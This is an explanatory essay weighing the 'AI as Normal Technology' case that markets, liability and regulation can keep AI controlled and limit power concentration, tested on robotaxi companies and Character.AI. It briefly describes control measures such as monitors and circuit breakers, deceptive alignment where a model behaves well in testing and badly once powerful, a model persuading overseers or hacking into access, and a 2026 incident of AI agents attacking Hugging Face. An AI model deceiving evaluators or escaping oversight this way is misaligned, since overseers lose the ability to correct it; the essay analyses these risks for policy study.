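# Whether market incentives and policy mechanisms can keep control over AI systems and limit the concentration of power

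## The argument from markets, policy and deployment

Control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability of people and organisations to direct, check, correct and stop it. They lose control when the system acts against the intent of those responsible for it and they fail to prevent or stop it in time. A separate worry is that AI may concentrate economic, political or military influence in a few people or organisations, with little outside check. Both worries have grown as companies have built stronger frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and deployed them with less supervision.

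Some argue that societies can keep control over AI and limit the concentration of power with the same methods they used for earlier technologies. Market incentives push firms to be careful, because a firm whose product fails loses sales, investment, staff or reputation. The law can punish carelessness where the market does not. The fullest statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. They contrast their view with the expectation of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability that might escape human control.

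Their argument runs in six steps:

1. The danger lies in power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and an AI system can become more capable without becoming more powerful.
2. Between trusting a model to behave well and approving everything it does, there are many ways to control it.
3. Firms will mostly use them, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.
4. Where the mistakes cost other people instead, regulation should fill the gap.
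5. Benefits and risks arise mainly when organisations put AI to use, and that takes long enough for people to notice trouble and respond.
6. Strengthening society's defences and spreading AI widely limits catastrophe and the concentration of power better than keeping AI in few hands.

### Capability, power and the forms of control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they disagree with the superintelligence school about what follows. That school fears that greater capability will bring AI systems greater power, and that powerful systems will then escape human control. Researchers who think nobody can stop very capable systems from gaining power focus on alignment, which means making a system act as its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power. For example, a model that can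 manage a pension fund gains power over one only when someone gives it control of the account.

The distinction is least secure when the capability is getting past limits. A model skilled at breaking into computers may gain access that nobody gave it, and one skilled at persuasion may do the same by convincing its overseers. On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. This prediction matters to their argument because they call the control problem much more tractable if AI systems do not greatly outperform AI-assisted people, and "especially" if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

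They place alignment at one extreme of the available methods, since it leaves safety decisions to the AI, and human review of every action at the other. They think such review tends to break down because the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor wins on speed. Most of the methods they recommend fall between these extremes. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can watch it in operation and alert a person when it behaves in ways its operators don't expect. A fail-safe returns a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and a circuit breaker halts it when some measure crosses a threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, borrowed from computer security, a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI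 oversee a more capable one.

Most of these techniques are old, which is part of their appeal. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, AI far below superintelligence can make people lose control, even if no AI gains it, by disrupting the means they use to get what they want. Unlike the narrower definition, which suits a product that misbehaves, this one also covers a slower loss in which each system obeys its owner but many other people can no longer direct their own affairs.

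### Who pays for a failure

Whether available control methods get used depends on commercial interest. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They add that a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before organisations trust it with major ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it, so it never reaches a position where taking orders too literally could do serious damage.

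This filter works only if a system's behavior on small tasks predicts its behavior on large ones. The superintelligence school fears deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and badly once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals. One of the main disputes between the two schools is whether those advantages will hold as models improve.

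A second difficulty, separate from deception, is that a firm weighs its own losses, but some of the cost of its failures may fall on others who are not compensated. Economists call such a cost an externality. Suppose an AI company can spend $50 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The precaution reduces the expected harm by 0.8 per cent of $10 billion, or $80 million, so it is worth $30 million more than it costs.

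Whether the company buys it depends on its own share of the loss. Write *C* for the cost of the precaution, *p* and *q* for the chance of the accident without and with it, and *L* for what the accident would cost the company itself. A company that cares only about money buys when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

If the company would bear the whole $10 billion loss, it expects to save $80 million and buys. If it would bear half, it expects to save $40 million and does not buy. If it can lose at most $1 billion, it expects to save only $8 million and again does not buy. Its loss might be limited in this way because $1 billion is all it owns and bankruptcy wipes out the rest of the debt. The company breaks even if it would bear $6.25 billion, or five-eighths of the harm.

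The sum helps explain which failures a market will prevent. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people harmed by one's product or conduct, can raise *L*, but only up to what the company can pay. If a company has $1 billion to lose, damages above that amount give it no further incentive to take the precaution. That incentive would have to come from a requirement imposed before the accident, such as compulsory insurance or a permit that depends on the precaution. Liability also depends on proof. If victims can show who harmed them only half the time, a company that is legally liable for all the harm expects to pay for half of it, and in the example it leaves the precaution out.

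The company must also have some idea of *p* and *q*. Insurers can work from long records of car accidents, but there is no comparable record for an AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that probability estimates for such events have no sound basis. They make this argument against governments that would restrict AI based on such estimates, but it applies equally to a company deciding how much to spend on safety. Market incentives should therefore work best on frequent, moderate and traceable harms, and worst on rare and enormous ones whose cause is hard to establish.

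Competition can make the shortfall worse. If one company spends the $50 million and its rivals do not, it may lose ground, and others then cut safety to keep up, in a race to the bottom. Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, wrote that leading AI laboratories face strong pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. He thought these two conditions made a clear case for regulation.

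Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny any of this. They describe races to the bottom as extremely common in industrial history and give American examples: steamboats in the nineteenth century, mining in the nineteenth and early twentieth, meatpacking around 1900, and garment factories and aviation in the early twentieth. Passengers could not judge whether a boiler was safe, and workers could not judge a mine shaft, so companies could skimp on safety and leave others to suffer for it. Once regulation made the companies bear the costs, the races stopped. These examples are good evidence that regulation can end such races, but weaker evidence that it does so quickly. The essay does not say how long people kept dying in these industries, and its dates for mining suggest decades.

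Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as an example of a race that regulation has not ended. They judge that market forces arguably did too little there and that regulators were slow. People can usually trace the harm from a vehicle crash to the product, which hurts the maker's reputation at once, but researchers still argue over whether recommendation algorithms cause the harm they seem to do to users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their evidence on transport comes mainly from self-driving firms, where they found that companies with better safety records did better commercially.

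The argument has two further limits, both acknowledged in the source. It excludes military AI, which involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need separate study. It also compares accidents with civilian AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because a country that runs unsafe reactors suffers most of the damage itself and so has little reason to compete with others by neglecting safety. That comparison does not extend to armed forces, which build systems in order to harm someone else.

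The other limit is company size, because market discipline assumes that a reckless company can fail without bringing down the rest of society. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company deploying AI might be so large that its bankruptcy would be "little consolation", since it might take civilisation down with it. They imagine an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, destroying data everywhere. They propose preventing any company from reaching that position. The claim that markets can keep AI under control therefore depends on first limiting the concentration of power, and evidence that this won't succeed weakens the claim.

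### Invention, deployment and diffusion

The claim that people will have time to respond depends on dividing technological change into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods and models that extend what AI can do. Innovation turns them into products and applications. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use one, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use through an economy and society, often with changes to laws, habits and the structure of firms. The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing the two authors' work for *Jotwell* (2026), gives a legal example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example from programming, in which the language model comes first, then a code editor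 that runs on it, then individuals who make simple apps with its help.

Deployment, which cuts across these stages, means putting an AI system to use outside the team that built it, either by releasing it to customers or by using it in an organisation's operations. Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Many decisions come between a new capability and its effects, and each gives a manager, customer, court or regulator a chance to intervene. Many limits on a system's power, such as permissions, budgets and laws, lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore think their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself.

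Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence that the chain is slow, both from history and from areas where errors are dangerous. Electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factories gained much from electricity only once their owners had redesigned them around it. In medicine, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had drawn on a diagnosis that a doctor had in effect already made. Narayanan and Kapoor see such failures as the reason cautious institutions hold back. The episode is also troubling, because hospitals discovered the fault by using the tool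 on patients.

How fast people are adopting AI is an empirical question, but even slow adoption would not protect against every risk. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) stress that attackers need not wait for organisations to change how they work. A criminal who gets a capable model can use it the same day. Their case on misuse therefore depends mostly on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers, and little on slow adoption.

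Development may also carry dangers. The scheme fits poorly when an AI company uses its own models, including unreleased ones, in its research and operations, because the system is already at work on real computers before any customer has adopted it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor from November 2025, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research. If they are right, the decisive events could take place inside a few companies, before the customers and most of the regulators on whom the argument relies are involved. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would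 take basic precautions.

### Resilience against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation is a policy of limiting powerful AI to a few actors to prevent misuse or loss of control. A government might require licences to build advanced models, restrict chip exports, or ban open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. Resilience is a policy of strengthening society's defences so that an attack or accident does limited harm, whoever has the technology.

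A fraudster planning a phishing attack can ask a model for a persuasive email, and the model cannot tell the request from ordinary marketing. A developer that blocked such requests would block the marketing too. Email filters, safer browsers and trained staff stop the fraud at a later stage, and they work equally well against a message that a person wrote. In biology, the corresponding defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict access to dangerous materials, since a bioweapon requires much more than information.

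Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation partly because they consider it impractical. Knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread, and the cost of training is falling. In their 2026 essay they add that nuclear controls could work, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of capabilities by months at most.

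Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction makes matters worse. If thousands of applications rely on one approved model, a single flaw exposes them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restriction also reduces competition, which concentrates power in the companies and governments that hold the licences. Resilience shifts decisions to the organisations and people who use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and several competing regulators for the same reason.

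Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is a gamble. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences help whatever AI turns out to be. Open releases and wide access help if AI is normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend pursuing these two policies cautiously and being ready to change course. However, a published model cannot be withdrawn, so a government that changes its mind can only prevent later releases.

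Ohm, who is broadly sympathetic, objects that they rely too heavily on resilience and say too little about how AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful. The objection has merit. An open model lets many people use AI, but running it on a large scale takes chips, data centres and money, and wide access to the model does not by itself spread ownership of those resources.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the other weakness themselves. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they consider the United States government poor at all of these. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain under-defended. They conclude that governments must get better at ordinary policymaking. But their case for markets also relies on government to fill the gaps that markets leave, and a government too gridlocked to fund hospital security may also be too gridlocked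 to fill those gaps.

### The tools of policy

Governments have at least seven instruments for changing what an AI company stands to lose or is free to do.

- Liability makes a company compensate people after its product or conduct has harmed them.
- Under licensing, a company needs official permission to operate, and the authority can withdraw it.
- Disclosure rules oblige a company to report what it knows about the risks and failures of its systems.
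- In an audit, someone independent of the builders checks a system or a company against a stated standard.
- Competition law allows authorities to block mergers and to punish conduct that shuts rivals out.
- Through procurement, a government sets conditions as a customer and can take its money elsewhere.
- Export controls stop companies from selling specified goods, such as advanced chips, to specified countries without permission.

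The right tool depends on the failure. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, advise policymakers to identify as precisely as they can both the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Liability suits a harm that victims can trace to a company able to pay. It fails in the $1 billion case above, where a licence might succeed. Some of the tools also have opposite effects on the concentration of power. Competition law reduces it, while a demanding licence can protect the few companies that can afford to comply, especially if regulatory capture lets the industry bend the rules in its favour.

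### Three questions for the evidence

An argument that relies on both markets and policy risks fitting any outcome, because its supporters can credit a success to whichever of the two was present and describe a failure as a gap that regulation has yet to fill. It is worth testing only if it rules some outcomes out. The same three questions apply to driverless cars, companion chatbots, the chip market and the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although these cases differ in almost every detail.

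1. Who bore the cost of failure? The argument predicts that the company responsible loses enough to change its conduct, or that the law makes it do so. A case counts against it if outsiders bore most of the harm and the company carried on much as before. Where the issue is power, the cost may be higher prices, lost rights or a lost say in decisions, and the people who pay it may have no way to make the powerful party feel it.

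2. What rule or authority stood behind the market? If a company behaved well only because a regulator could shut it down, the case supports policy and says little for markets alone. If no authority had the power to act, or one had it and did not use it in time, the case counts against the argument as a whole. So does a case in which the authority itself was the danger, for instance a government that used its power over a company to escape a check on its own conduct.

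3. Did the outcome come before or after wide use? The argument needs failures to show themselves while deployment is still limited enough for people to correct them. Serious harm during development, testing or internal use would count against it, and so would adoption so fast that correction came too late. A lasting concentration of power would count in the same way if a few companies had secured it through chips, capital or unreleased models before most customers had made any choice.

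## Driverless cars and the power to revoke a licence

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the most favourable case for the argument from markets and policy. The comparison involves four American companies: the ride-hailing firm Uber, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, the carmaker Tesla, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Uber and Cruise stopped building robotaxis after their cars hit pedestrians. Waymo, the only one of the four that publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, became the market leader. This fits the claim that unsafe firms lose. It is less clear that customers caused the two failures, because a public authority also ordered each company's cars off the road.

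### The four companies

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with an employee at the wheel but without the testing permit that California required. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of the 16 cars, and Uber moved the programme to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the employee at the wheel had been looking at a phone. It also faulted Uber, whose software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in that company.

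In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over robotaxis with the DMV, allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Within days a Cruise car and a fire engine collided at a junction, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reported.

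On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then struck her and dragged her 20 feet. According to Smart Cities Dive, the DMV told reporters that Cruise at first withheld the part of its video that showed the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) called the cars unsafe for the public and cited misrepresentation of safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

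The federal penalty was about one twenty-thousandth of Cruise's operating losses. Cruise admitted sending a false report about the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. General Motors (GM) stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise had by then lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

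Tesla instead sells driver assistance to ordinary motorists, who must watch the road and remain responsible for the car, so the driver and anyone the car hits bear much of the burden when the system fails. California's driverless permits do not cover such systems, so the DMV could not ground them as it had grounded Cruise. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 after NHTSA concluded that its Autopilot software did too little to keep drivers attentive. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in 2019. Tesla continued to sell the software, and at the time of the verdict it was still the world's most valuable carmaker. It was late to enter the robotaxi business and opened its first service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

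Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and opened a driverless service to the public only in 2020, in Phoenix. Before it releases a new version of its system, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Even so, in May 2025 it recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after repeated collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, according to Semafor. Robotaxi recalls often involve only a software update. Waymo now operates in 11 American cities and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as two years earlier, according to NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies.

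### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, it covered 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers, or 82 per cent fewer. The count includes injuries to people inside or outside the Waymo, and crashes that were someone else's fault.

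Waymo's own researchers designed the analysis, using methods from peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The researchers count Waymo's crashes using the reports that federal rules require the company to file. They calculate the human crash rate from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate, because a federal study estimated that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes.

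The comparison group is everyone who drives in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. Waymo has no crash rate for such drivers, but it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. In that study, its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

Empty cars raise another doubt, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 per cent rarer. This is a good answer, though it doesn't address the extra traffic.

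The best outside check on Waymo's safety figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the IIHS reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. They had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Their overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

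IIHS still had to get the mileage from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot work out how often their cars crash per mile. Even Waymo has not driven far enough to show whether its cars kill fewer people, since deaths are much rarer than injuries. Its figures also leave out freeways, where it had problems in 2026.

### The freeway ban

On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into construction zones on Bay Area freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) includes a post by a passenger who described a car that went through cones and sped away from the police. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to change their software. It resumed the rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles at the end of July, according to *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix*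 (Talk 650 KSTE, 2026).

The repair failed on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were at work, despite the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The ban has no fixed end, and Waymo must show the DMV that it has corrected the fault before the ban can be lifted. Its cars may still use city streets.

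Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statements that it did so to evaluate its performance and that the Route 101 incident had caused no collision or injury. The suspension is some evidence that market incentives work, because Waymo gave up business that the California order had left it free to keep, though it may also have wanted to act before other regulators did. But Waymo's conduct before the ban is a reason not to rely on such incentives alone. It had strong commercial reasons to fix the construction-zone fault, which had already cost it two months of freeway rides, yet it returned the cars to the freeway without solving the problem.

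### Why revocation works on the road

Three conditions make driverless car companies unusually easy to discipline. Crashes happen in front of witnesses, cameras and often the police, and federal rules require companies to report them. Investigators can usually trace the cause, because the cars record what their sensors detected and there is no driver to share the blame. *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*, an essay on Cruise's 2023 crash with a fire engine, noted that the company's data would show exactly when the car had detected the engine and which other actions its software had evaluated. The essay said that Tesla's system would probably be harder to examine. Finally, a company needs a permit to operate, and the DMV can withdraw it in a day.

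A permit also overcomes some weaknesses of liability. The company in the earlier example skipped a $50 million precaution because it stood to lose too little. A robotaxi company that loses its permit can lose its whole business in a state, a far bigger loss than Cruise's $500,000 fine. The state also does not have to prove how much harm the company did or wait for a victim. Nobody was hurt on Route 101, so a court would have had little to compensate, but the DMV could act on the near miss.

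The DMV can also withdraw part of a permission. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet before it suspended the permits, it still let Cruise test with a driver, and it barred Waymo only from freeways. If the only penalty were a complete ban, officials might hesitate to use it against a service that is mostly safe.

Regulators also acted at a good time, correcting faults long before most people depended on the technology. During the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars covered less than one mile for every 4,000 that people drove in the same places. The early correction did not help Elaine Herzberg or the woman in San Francisco, who were the first people harmed by the two companies' failures.

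Each of the three conditions can fail even for driverless cars. Cruise hid the worst part of a crash on a city street. Uber escaped California's rules by crossing a state border, and Tesla's driver assistance falls outside the permit system. Where harms are hard to trace, as with companion chatbots, even an authority with the power to revoke a licence may not know when to use it.

### Did safety cause the success?

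Money may instead explain why Cruise's robotaxi business closed and Waymo succeeded. According to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, GM said it closed the business because of the time and resources needed to grow it and the increasing competition. It did not cite safety, and Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that Cruise was already resuming operations when GM pulled out. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, could carry losses for longer. It could also pay for more testing and a slower launch, so its wealth may explain both Waymo's safety and its success.

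Still, the crash and the suspension must have affected GM's calculations. They kept Cruise from running a driverless service for more than a year while Waymo expanded, so the two reasons GM gave, the cost of catching up and a more competitive market, were partly consequences of the safety failure.

Better technology could produce the same pattern without anyone rewarding safety as such. Software that drives well avoids crashes and also gets passengers to their destination without stalling at unusual junctions. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this explanation, since they argue that poorly controlled AI makes a poor product. But it limits how widely the lesson applies, because driving safely is most of a taxi's job, whereas other AI products may sell well while harming their users.

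Four companies are also a very small sample. If safety made no difference, the safest of the four would still have a one in four chance of being the most successful. The safety ranking is also uncertain, because only Waymo's crash rate is known, and people judge Uber and Cruise largely by the accidents that came before their exits. That makes the link between poor safety and failure partly circular. Including more companies would weaken the link further. Ford and Volkswagen closed their robotaxi venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any comparable scandal, because profits looked too far away. Tesla prospered despite a long series of crashes and investigations, mostly by selling cars that people drive themselves.

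Counting only the sanctions imposed may understate the effect of safety, since fear of a sanction can change what a company does beforehand. After a Waymo allegedly ran over a cat in San Francisco, Semafor argued that a single human death could shut the company down, and that Google had launched the service slowly because it understood this. That is plausible, but it is a journalist's interpretation of Google's motives.

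On balance, the four histories support a narrower claim than Narayanan and Kapoor's. A robotaxi company can lose its business after a serious safety failure if an official has the power to stop the cars. It is unknown whether passengers would abandon a less safe company on their own, partly because nobody publishes crash rates for them to compare.

### Money, permission and the number of companies left

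Buchanan's *About Those Driverless Cars and the Political Power Play Behind Them* argues that Waymo's wealth has led weak state and local politicians to approve a dangerous technology before it was ready. The column gives no crash figures for Waymo, and the IIHS results contradict its claim of danger, though only for city streets. The freeway ban is also hard to explain if Waymo's money controls the regulator, because the DMV acted against one of the richest companies in the industry, in its home state, over incidents that had injured nobody.

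Refusing permission has a downside too. Semafor cites a 2017 report from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that early release would prevent more deaths than waiting for far better cars. Robotaxis that were only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over three decades. An official who approves an imperfect robotaxi may be weak, as Buchanan thinks, or may have judged that it is still safer than a human driver.

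This reply leaves part of the objection unanswered. The utilities commission allowed round-the-clock robotaxis in San Francisco even though the city wanted safety requirements first, and federal rules still let companies withhold their mileage. Neither fact proves that money decided the matter. But a company that wanted to use its wealth politically would gain more by influencing what the rules require than by buying approval for an unsafe car, and a good safety record would not rule out such influence.

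Strict safety enforcement can also reduce competition. By suspending Cruise, the DMV removed Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco, and after GM's exit Tesla was the only pure-play automaker still pursuing robotaxis, according to Mathews (2024). It is hard for new companies to enter the market. Cruise spent billions without establishing a lasting service, and a newcomer cannot demonstrate a low crash rate without millions of driverless miles, which it needs a permit to collect in California. Amazon's Zoox and a few others are still trying, but a market of one or two companies is likely if proof of safety keeps getting more expensive and the leader already has most of the evidence.

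That would weaken the power that makes regulation effective in this case. California can ban Waymo from freeways without much disruption to the public because passengers still have other ways to travel. If one company carried a large share of a city's trips, grounding its fleet would strand people, so officials would be more reluctant to do it. They would also need the power more, since one fault in shared software can affect every car at once, as the recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles showed.

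Regulators could reduce the risk by making every company report its driverless mileage as a condition of its permit. Insurers and passengers could then compare companies, and a small firm with a good record could prove it. IIHS wants better national data because its researchers had to sort the crash reports by hand. Its study, *Rise of the machines*, calls that method unsustainable as fleets grow. Mileage reporting will be easier to require while several companies still need permits and no city depends on any one of them.

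## Companion chatbots, lawsuits and insurance

Harm from social media feeds, Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of market failure, is much harder to trace than a robotaxi crash. A platform's algorithm picks the posts in each user's feed, usually to keep that user on the platform. If a teenager becomes depressed after two years of heavy use, the feed may have caused the depression, the depression may have caused the heavy use, or both may come from trouble at home. Nobody can observe the same teenager without the feed. The platform also earns advertising money from every extra hour of use, so any harm does not cost it sales the way a crash costs a robotaxi company.

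The company that runs a feed is best placed to study its effects on people, but the research may be used against it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research on Instagram in which 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Lawyers and officials have since used such documents against the company, now called Meta. Dozens of American states sued it in October 2023 over harm to young users. In August 2026, almost twenty years after Facebook introduced its News Feed, Meta reached what *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls a landmark settlement.

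Harm from companion chatbots, which play a character and keep up a relationship with the user, is somewhat easier to investigate than harm from feeds. Both kinds of harm are private and build up over months, but the company usually has a record of what its chatbot said. That record can't show whether the conversation caused what the user did next.

### Character.AI

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters and publish them for others to talk to, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In an October 2026 court notice, state attorneys general put its audience at more than 20 million people a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

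Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, and other families later sued too. A federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case in May 2025. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle it and four related cases, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Because they settled, no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused a death or how much care Character.AI should have taken.

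In late 2025, while the suits were pending, the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step it described as more conservative than those of its peers. This is evidence that lawsuits can change a company's conduct, although lawmakers were also pressing it. But the change was slow, coming about a year after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son died.

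Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company's accounts suggest that the main cause was the gap between its computing costs and its revenue, rather than the market punishing it for carelessness. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that in 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never rose above $5.3 million a month. It would have lost money even without the lawsuits. Koebler argues that many AI companies have similar costs, and that the larger ones survive because investors keep funding them or because they have advertising income. The lawsuits may have deterred such investors from funding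 Character.AI, but nobody has shown how much they mattered.

The bankruptcy could not reach the people who had gained most. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google hired the founders and reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and buy out its investors.

In bankruptcy, Character.AI put its platform up for auction together with more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Children had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret. The bidder offered $10 million in cash, under terms that did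 not limit how it could use or resell the data. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that the company had promised not to sell users' data and that state law forbade the sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Character.ai now says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18 to the buyer, which is much of what the states wanted. That promise does not clearly cover people who wrote to the chatbots as children and have since turned 18. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

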